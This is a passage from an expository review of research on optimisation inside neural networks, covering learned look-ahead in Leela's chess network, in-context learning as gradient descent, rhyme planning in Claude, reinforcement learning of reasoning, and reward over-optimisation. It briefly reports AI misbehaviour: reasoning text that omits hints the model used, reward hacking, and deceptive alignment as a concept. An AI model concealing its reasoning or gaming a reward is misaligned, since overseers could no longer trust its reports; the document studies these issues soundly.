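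3. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the shares of visits, and its value closer to the result.
4. The improved network guides the next searches.

In AlphaZero, the loss for one position is

$$L(\theta) = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is that move's share of the visits. The network's prediction of the result is $v$, and $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The last term is weight decay. Leela's network predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so its value term has a different form, but it learns from the same information.

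Suppose 600 of a search's 800 visits go to move A, 150 to B and 50 to C. The target is then 75% for A, 19% for B and 6% for C. If the network's probabilities were 30%, 50% and 20%, the middle term would be 1.13 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.70 if they matched the target exactly. The update therefore raises the probability of A, and the next search that reaches a similar position starts with better probabilities.

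The loop turns direct optimisation into amortised optimisation, since the weights come to store some of what each search found. The base objective also changes as the network improves, because its formula stays the same but its targets come from searches guided by an earlier version of the network. A blind spot in the network can therefore pass into the search and then into the next target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes two precautions against this in Leela's training. The program adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, and it treats every untried move there as a certain win until the search has visited it once.

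Neither precaution helps with positions that never come up in self-play. Some attacks on Go programs, covered in a later section, exploit weaknesses that self-play did not remove.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the tree search and studied the moves that Leela's network picks in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It learned from the searches of an earlier Leela model instead of its own games. Without any search, it plays at a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

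Leela's network represents each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model represents each token, so Jenner and colleagues could examine whether the squares of future moves affect its choice of the current move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since rules of thumb are least likely to be enough in these positions. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

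"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" mainly used activation patching to study Leela's network. The researchers made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the solution. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the spoiled version. If the network's confidence in the correct move fell a lot, that square must have held information the network needed. The researchers chose changes that affected Leela's network strongly and a weaker network only slightly, so that the test would pick out abilities that Leela had and the weaker network lacked.

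In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 squares with no special role would lower it from 50% to only about 37%. The network's choice of first move depended on information at a square to which it would not move a piece until its next turn.

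Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. One head in the twelfth layer often copies from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In each forward pass, the network computes about 1.5 million numbers that control such copying. Setting only the number for this head and this pair of squares to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a network with random weights.

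This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network solves. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines, so it shows look-ahead but not search.

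Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for longer look-ahead and for comparison. Patching showed effects from the fifth move in most types of puzzle and from the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, in some, though a probe could read the seventh only poorly. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also seems to copy information from these later moves. It responds to certain patterns of captures wherever they occur in the sequence, and it matters most when checkmate is near. Another head matters more in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

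To test whether the network compares plans, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half of the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network had been using the third move as a reason to play the patched line. It is the closest result in chess to evidence of an internal comparison of plans.

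Cruz nevertheless doesn't claim to have shown true planning rather than sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces makes two squares important together, which might produce similar results without the network ever working out what happens after a move. The Sokoban researchers identified weights that extend a path by one square and weights that erase it, but nobody has yet described Leela's algorithm in that much detail.

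### When the last layers override the look-ahead

A network may not act on an algorithm found inside it. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined which moves the same Leela network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and applied the output stage to what was left, a technique known as the logit lens. In one puzzle that the network solves, the top-ranked move was a greedy capture in the early layers, a check by the ninth, a quiet rook move at the twelfth and the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. Playing strength rises with depth, from an Elo rating of 1,117 near the twelfth layer to 1,670 at the layer before last and 2,268 for the full network.

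In many other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some middle layer, but another move has replaced it by the last layer. Using the filters that Jenner and colleagues applied to solved puzzles, Sandmann and co-authors found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. They included a puzzle only if the network could find the rest of the solution after being given the correct first move.

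A correct move might rank first in one of the 15 layers by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle with a checkmate two turns away, cutting the single connection in the twelfth layer reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network's look-ahead had supported the correct move, but not strongly enough to make it the final choice. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it.

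Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% have a solution that involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and co-authors attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, in the chess sense of protecting one's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. They measured how much each layer favours such moves and found that this preference grows through the late layers.

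They then tested the explanation by steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one layer to shift them in a chosen direction. They used ordinary games to calculate which direction would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They applied it at the layer before last, with a strength chosen on a separate set of puzzles. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost, and random directions had much less effect.

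Steering probably does more than remove the override, though. In the general set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will do better on them whether or not it had forgotten the solutions. The result is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but 71.7% isn't necessarily the share of puzzles for which caution is the whole cause. Sandmann and co-authors found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, and they don't explain how the last layers implement the preference.

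### The training target and the searched move

Sandmann and co-authors tested whether the network forgot the correct move because its training targets favoured the safe one. They ran Leela's original self-play search on each forgotten puzzle and examined the target it would have produced. On average, the target put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it had picked.

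The objective would have favoured the right answer, but the positions most likely never occurred in training. The figures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggest why gradient descent would keep a last layer that makes these mistakes. The last layer raises the move part of the loss from 1.72 nats to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles, but lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. Solved puzzles are nearly three times as common, so the average over both sets falls from 1.21 to 0.98. The last layer presumably helps even more in ordinary games, judging by the gain of about 600 Elo points. Gradient descent reduces the average loss, which falls even though the loss on forgotten puzzles rises.

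When Leela plays a game, the tree search corrects most of these mistakes because the correct move's higher value estimates eventually outweigh its low prior. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Leela plays the correct first move at each search budget. The comparison version differs only in taking its priors from the second-to-last layer.

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles, normal network | Forgotten puzzles, priors from the layer before last | Solved puzzles, normal network | Solved puzzles, priors from the layer before last |
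|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

With one node, Leela does no search and plays the move its network rates highest. On forgotten puzzles, the normal version needs 32 nodes to do slightly better than the comparison version does with 8. On solved puzzles, the last layer helps, but a 32-node search removes almost all of that advantage. A few failures remain because search depends on the value estimate. In most of the 49 forgotten puzzles where the training search missed the solution, this estimate rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search rarely visited it.

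In these positions, the training objective, the learned algorithm, the network's output and the output after search don't all favour the same move. Someone who knew only the objective would expect the network to play the winning move, as would someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the output. Testing the network without search would show that both were wrong about the network by itself, but it would also suggest that Leela can't solve these puzzles, when it solves 99.1% of them with 2,048 nodes. Leela still gets 46.3% of them wrong with 8 nodes, so testing it only with 2,048 nodes would hide a weakness that remains when time is short.

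## Language models: learning in context, planning ahead and reasoning in text

Text has no fixed rules like those of Sokoban and chess, and the most exact work on optimisation inside language models concerns a simpler ability, called in-context learning. Given a few solved examples in a prompt, a language model can often solve a new one, although its weights stay the same. According to *Learning without training* (2025), a prominent hypothesis is that the network runs something like gradient descent during the forward pass, in effect fine-tuning itself on the prompt.

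### A gradient step in one attention layer

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens. The layer computes three lists of numbers from every token: a key, a value and a query. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each key to get a similarity score, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead.

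Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one linear attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt gives $N$ pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and asks for the $y$ that belongs to a new number $x_q$. A simple model predicts $y$ as $w \times x$. If $w$ starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

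$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

A linear attention layer also computes the last expression, without having to store $w_1$, if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are the $y_i$, its query is $x_q$, and it scales its output by $\eta/N$.

For example, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) from the earlier one-weight model, the correct $y$ for $x = 4$ is 12. The similarity scores are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 60. With a learning rate of 0.2, the layer multiplies this sum by 0.1 and predicts 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since $w_1$ is 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5 and 1.5 × 4 = 6.

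More layers can take more steps. The first layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's $y$, which leaves 1.5 and 3. A second identical layer fits these remainders and adds 3 to the prediction, making it 9, and a third raises it to 10.5.

The learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so it can't change from one prompt to the next. A rate of 0.4 would give the correct 12 in one step here, but if the examples were (1, 3) and (3, 9), the same rate would give 24. Training has to find a rate that works well on average across the training prompts.

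### Do trained networks find this solution?

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a constant supply of new regression problems, typically with ten examples each. They compared it with the constructed layer on 10,000 further problems, and the two made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, they could average the two sets of weights without increasing the loss. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the trained layer's loss rose just as it did for gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

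*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why the match is so close. On random linear regression problems, one such layer reaches its lowest loss when its weights perform one gradient step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, to correct for the loss being much steeper in some directions than in others.

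These networks had practised nothing but regression, and each token contained an $x$ together with its $y$. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to how language models learn. They trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences from simulated systems, where each token was a list of numbers. In the simplest case, a matrix turned each state $s_t$ into the next, and every sequence had its own matrix. To predict well, the network had to estimate this matrix from the sequence so far. The hypothesis was that it would do so by reducing

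$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is a temporary estimate of the matrix, held in the network's activations. This is an inner objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and von Oswald and colleagues use their term mesa-optimisation for the process. The base objective measures errors on the next token over all training sequences, and the inner objective measures errors on the earlier tokens of one sequence.

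A one-layer network again learned a nearly exact gradient step. In deeper networks with linear attention, the 3,200 parameters in each attention head could be replaced by an expression with 16, with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence from standard softmax transformers was less direct. Models with three and seven layers had almost the same prediction errors as three and seven steps of a proposed algorithm, respectively, and probes could read the next token more accurately from later layers. Both results fit the hypothesis, but different algorithms can have the same error.

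The most instructive result on inner objectives came when von Oswald and colleagues gave these networks ordinary regression problems, written as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks improved with more examples, despite never having been trained on such problems, but they did worse than they could have because they had learned to treat every token as a prediction target for the one before it. In the new format, that is right for $x_1$ and $y_1$ but wrong for $y_1$ and $x_2$, which are unrelated. Ten examples contain nine of these false pairs. The inner optimiser therefore still worked, but it optimised a criterion that suited its training data and not the new task. This is a harmless case of the mismatch in the red-door maze.

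### Large pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that it shows what transformers can do, not what a language model trained on ordinary text does. They tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and found two ways in which its in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

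The first difference between in-context learning and a gradient step on a whole batch is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, because each token in these models can only use the tokens before it. Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. LLaMA's output probabilities varied more across these orders when the examples were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with fine-tuning methods that take the examples one batch at a time and so can also be affected by order.

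They also fine-tuned the model on the examples, removed the examples from the prompt, and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. These two lists overlapped less than two lists from in-context learning with the examples in different orders. The fine-tuned model was also often less accurate. On the news task, it reached 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

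This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model itself. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small temporary model inside the activations, because nobody knows where in LLaMA such a model would be. Shen and colleagues tried two likely groups of weights and acknowledge that they could not search all of them. They also argue that the constructed key and query matrices would be almost all zeros, unlike LLaMA's. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so many matrices without zeros would have the same effect.

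One rival explanation, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), attributes much of in-context learning to induction heads. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which is closer to looking up a similar case than to fitting a model. Both mechanisms begin with a layer that copies information from the previous token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and finds that the two are separate but correlated in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

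Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with two simple classifiers that learned from the same examples. One was logistic regression, which is normally fitted by a method such as gradient descent. The other was nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. On average, the language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours. On one set of news articles, all five systems were 88% or 89% accurate with ten examples. On a set of film reviews, the classifiers were 72% and 73% accurate, and the language models were between 90% and 93% accurate. Narnoli and Surdeanu think the models rely on what they learned in training when the examples aren't very relevant.

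Matching answers can't show which algorithm a model uses, and logistic regression is only one of the methods that gradient descent can fit. Still, one mechanism seems unlikely to account for all in-context learning in large models. These models can look up similar cases, recognise a familiar task and perhaps fit something new, and the mix probably depends on the prompt.

### Building the inner optimiser into the network

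If a transformer needs many layers to approximate a regression, designers can save it the trouble by providing a layer that solves the regression outright. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, did this in language models with up to a billion parameters. At every token, each of their "Mesa" layers finds the matrix $\Phi$ that best maps the keys so far to their values:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty on large } \Phi$$

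The full version also lets the layer forget older tokens. In the example with 3 and 6, such a layer would immediately find a weight of almost exactly 3, whatever the spacing of the inputs. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve such equations in repeated steps.

The billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size and training data, but it was better early in a text and worse later. It scored 10.1% against the transformer's 7.0% on unscrambling words from 100 examples, but 41.8% against 52.3% on tasks that require finding facts in the prompt. So a better regression solver didn't make up for lacking ordinary attention's access to every earlier token.

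The number of steps the solver takes can also vary with the input. With a fixed budget, it took 30 steps for every token. When von Oswald and colleagues let it stop as soon as its error was small enough, it took about nine steps on average and performed equally well. The number of steps is therefore a search budget inside a forward pass.

MesaNet differs from a learned optimiser because people wrote its optimisation procedure and the general form of its criterion, a squared error. Training determined the keys and values, and therefore what each layer fits. Von Oswald and colleagues also note that training discovers the objectives but not the optimiser. Someone reading the code could tell that the network optimises, but not what any particular layer's regression is for.

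### Fitting a regression and pursuing a goal

These networks meet the 2019 definition fairly well, at least when they take several steps, because they search possible values of $\Phi$ using an internal criterion. But these values are only settings of a temporary model, and the criterion is how well that model fits numbers in the prompt. The process does not predict the effects of an output or rank states of the world. The fitted model disappears when the prompt ends, so the process also fails the first condition for deceptive alignment, an objective that extends across weight updates.

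The mathematics is also less special than it sounds. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review the same identity in the other direction. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent computes

$$W_T\,q = W_0\,q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,(x_t^{\top} q)$$

where $q$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ its starting weights, $x_t$ its input at training step $t$, and $v_t$ the correction made at that step. This is linear attention over the whole training history. Since nearly every neural network has such layers, the resemblance between attention and gradient descent is no sign of agency. What the in-context results do contribute is a counterexample to the view that gradient descent can't build an optimiser into a forward pass. It can, for a problem as regular as least squares.

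### Planning a rhyme

Writing rhyming verse requires something closer to a plan, since the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to fit that ending. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. They then traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

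In the main example, the first line of a couplet is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Claude ends the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The represented word therefore affected the whole line, not just its ending.

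The experiment resembles the chess studies, in which changing information about a later move changed the choice of the present one. It goes slightly further because two candidate words were active together. But it doesn't show how the model chose between them, or whether it considered what a line ending in "habit" would be like. It is therefore strong evidence of look-ahead but only a hint of search. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism.

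Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) repeated the rhyming task with a much smaller open model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They counted the model as planning only if it represented a future word in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. By this test, Gemma wrote its rhymes without planning, choosing each rhyming word only when it reached that position. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even within one answer. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions refined its existing planning rather than creating it. The models differ too much in size for the rhyming result to count as a failed replication, but it does mean that a well-formed couplet doesn't prove the model planned the rhyme.

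Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why next-token training might produce look-ahead. Later tokens can reuse what the network computed for earlier ones, so gradient descent may train it to prepare information that is useful only later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, information that helps with the present token may also happen to help with later ones. To test which occurs, they trained some models with the gradients from later tokens cut off, so that training did not reward preparation. Pre-caching clearly occurred in an artificial task. In small models trained on ordinary text, cutting the gradients made little difference, but the effect grew with model size, so larger models seem to pre-cache more.

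### Reasoning in text

A forward pass has a limited number of steps, but a model can carry out longer computations by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reading back its intermediate results. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to use chains of thought well.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero experiment came closest to a pure test because it started from a model that had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. The model received mathematics and programming problems and wrote its reasoning, then an answer. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and code that passed its tests, and gave equal weight to following the required format. Nothing scored the individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in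 this experiment because of the risk of reward hacking.

The training method is a form of policy gradient. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward is compared with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an $A$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. Training then makes answers with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely.

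Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to check its work, even if checking itself is not rewarded. Suppose the model is right in 60% of the answers where it rechecks a calculation and in 40% of the others. Answers with a check will receive higher rewards on average, so the update will make checking more common. The same applies to trying another approach after a dead end or working longer on a hard problem. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps more often. Its success rate on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

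Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the model DeepSeek started from produced passages of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. They also found a flaw in the update rule. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Part of the growth in answer length may therefore have come from this flaw rather than from any benefit of thinking longer.

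DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search with a language model and reported that it didn't work well. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and a reliable scorer for half-finished reasoning is hard to train. The trained model has no separate scorer. In effect, it uses a learned procedure to allocate the computation for search. It proposes an approach, checks whether the result looks right, and decides when to stop, all in one stream of text.

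Reasoning in text is hard to place among the three levels. It resembles a learned optimiser because training produced both the search procedure and the criterion, which is whatever makes the model treat a step as wrong. But the options are in the text, outside the network's activations, and the search runs over thousands of forward passes. It resembles deployment search because the user pays for every extra token and a longer search often gives a better answer. But no outside program generates the candidates or selects among them. Much as in the AlphaZero loop, successful attempts during training also change the weights that produce later attempts.

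People can read the reasoning text a model writes as it searches, but developers warn against treating it as a full account of the computation. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that succeeds more often after training may have learned something new, or it may find answers more reliably that it could already find occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass-at-$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It is the best-of-$n$ formula with a perfect checker. To estimate it, they draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

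$$\text{pass-at-}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An untrained model might solve every problem in a benchmark 5% of the time, while a trained one solves 70% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model would solve 63% of them on average and the untrained one 5%. With 64 attempts at each, the untrained model would solve about 96%, while the trained one would still solve only 70%. In this example, training makes the model far more useful but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

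Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across several model families, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts. With many attempts, often tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one comparison on AIME problems, both versions solved 63.3%, the base model alone solved another 13.3%, and the trained model alone solved none. On MATH500, a larger and easier set, the base model alone solved 3.6% and the trained model alone 1.0%. By contrast, training a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

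One difficulty is that lucky guesses count as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked, so guessing can't explain all the successes. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, the trained model kept its lead at large $k$ on several benchmarks. Another language model graded the reasoning, so its mistakes affect the result.

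A different reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of problem that the original model had failed at on every attempt. The largest gains were on tasks where the original was weakest, as one would expect if the base model had already been trained on so much mathematics and programming that there was little left to discover in either.

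Controlled experiments help define a new ability more precisely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two operations then let it combine more than two, which it had not practised. Supervised training on correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also built their training data from scratch. They found that reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities only when the problems were slightly too hard for it but not out of reach.

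The group comparison would lead one to expect this, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Reinforcement learning can therefore only start from things the model sometimes does, but a long series of small extensions may still end far from the starting point. Tests can also miss things the model does rarely. A model that fails 256 times in a row might still have a success rate of 1%, in which case an ability that seems new after training was already there. The results of Yue and colleagues seem to describe short training on familiar subjects fairly well, but they seem a poor guide to the limits of reinforcement learning.

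### How coherent is the optimiser?

An agent that pursued the wrong objective competently would make the same kind of mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to ask how language models fail, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

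Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter. If the right answer is 10 and four runs all give 12, the mean squared error is 4, and all of it comes from bias. If the runs give 6, 8, 12 and 14, their average is right, but the mean squared error is 10. All of it comes from variance, so incoherence is 100%.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science questions, software engineering and questions about the model's own safety-related preferences. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less.

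Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser step by step on a simple loss surface, a task where the right behaviour is to follow one objective. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right direction before they learned to follow it reliably. Coherent optimisation thus seems to take extra training even after a network has learned the right target. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

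The measurements support a narrower conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although total error falls from 10 to 2. The models have also changed since the study. The study provides little evidence about deceptive alignment, because a system that acted on a harmful objective only in rare circumstances would show almost no bias on ordinary tasks.

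Variance is also the part of the error that search at deployment can most easily remove. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made the results more coherent, and R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts. But averaging or voting doesn't remove bias, so a model that looks erratic in a single run could become part of a much steadier system that still makes any consistent errors the model has.

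## What happens when the criterion is wrong

An error in the criterion can do more harm than a consistent error in the model, because stronger selection returns more of the options that benefit from it. A test suite may miss a bug and a reward model may overrate long answers, so nearly every criterion is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The proxy score $U$ of an answer has two parts:

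$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on $U$ that $V$ gets worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Why harder selection favours error

An answer can earn a high proxy score by being good or by being overrated, and the top scorers tend to be both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a simple case, in which value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If both average zero, the expected true value of an answer with proxy score $u$ is

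$$u \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ each have a standard deviation of 1, so that on average half of any proxy score is error. The best of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 on average but be worth 1.25, and the best of 1,000 will score 4.6 but be worth 2.3. The overstatement nearly doubles, but under these assumptions more selection always helps.

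It can stop helping if extreme errors are too common. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers keeping only the answers that score above some bar, then raising the bar. The result depends partly on whether the error in the score is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is, or heavy-tailed. If the error is independent of the true value and sufficiently light-tailed, the average true value of the remaining answers rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the average eventually falls back to that of unselected answers.

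For example, let $V$ be normal as before, and let the error exceed any $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^3$. Answers that score above 4 have an average true value of about 1.1, but those that score above 20 average only 0.15. The chance that an answer's true value exceeds 20 is about one in $10^{89}$, while the chance that its error does is one in 8,000, so almost every answer that scores above 20 is an ordinary one with a huge error.

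Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, and makes unbiased, light-tailed errors about mediocre ones. Since those errors are more variable than true quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers. (The paper gives the limit of the true value as 0. With its numbers the limit should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case further selection stops helping.)

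Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only 0.026 and require 13 nats of KL divergence. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. But the errors probably depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall.

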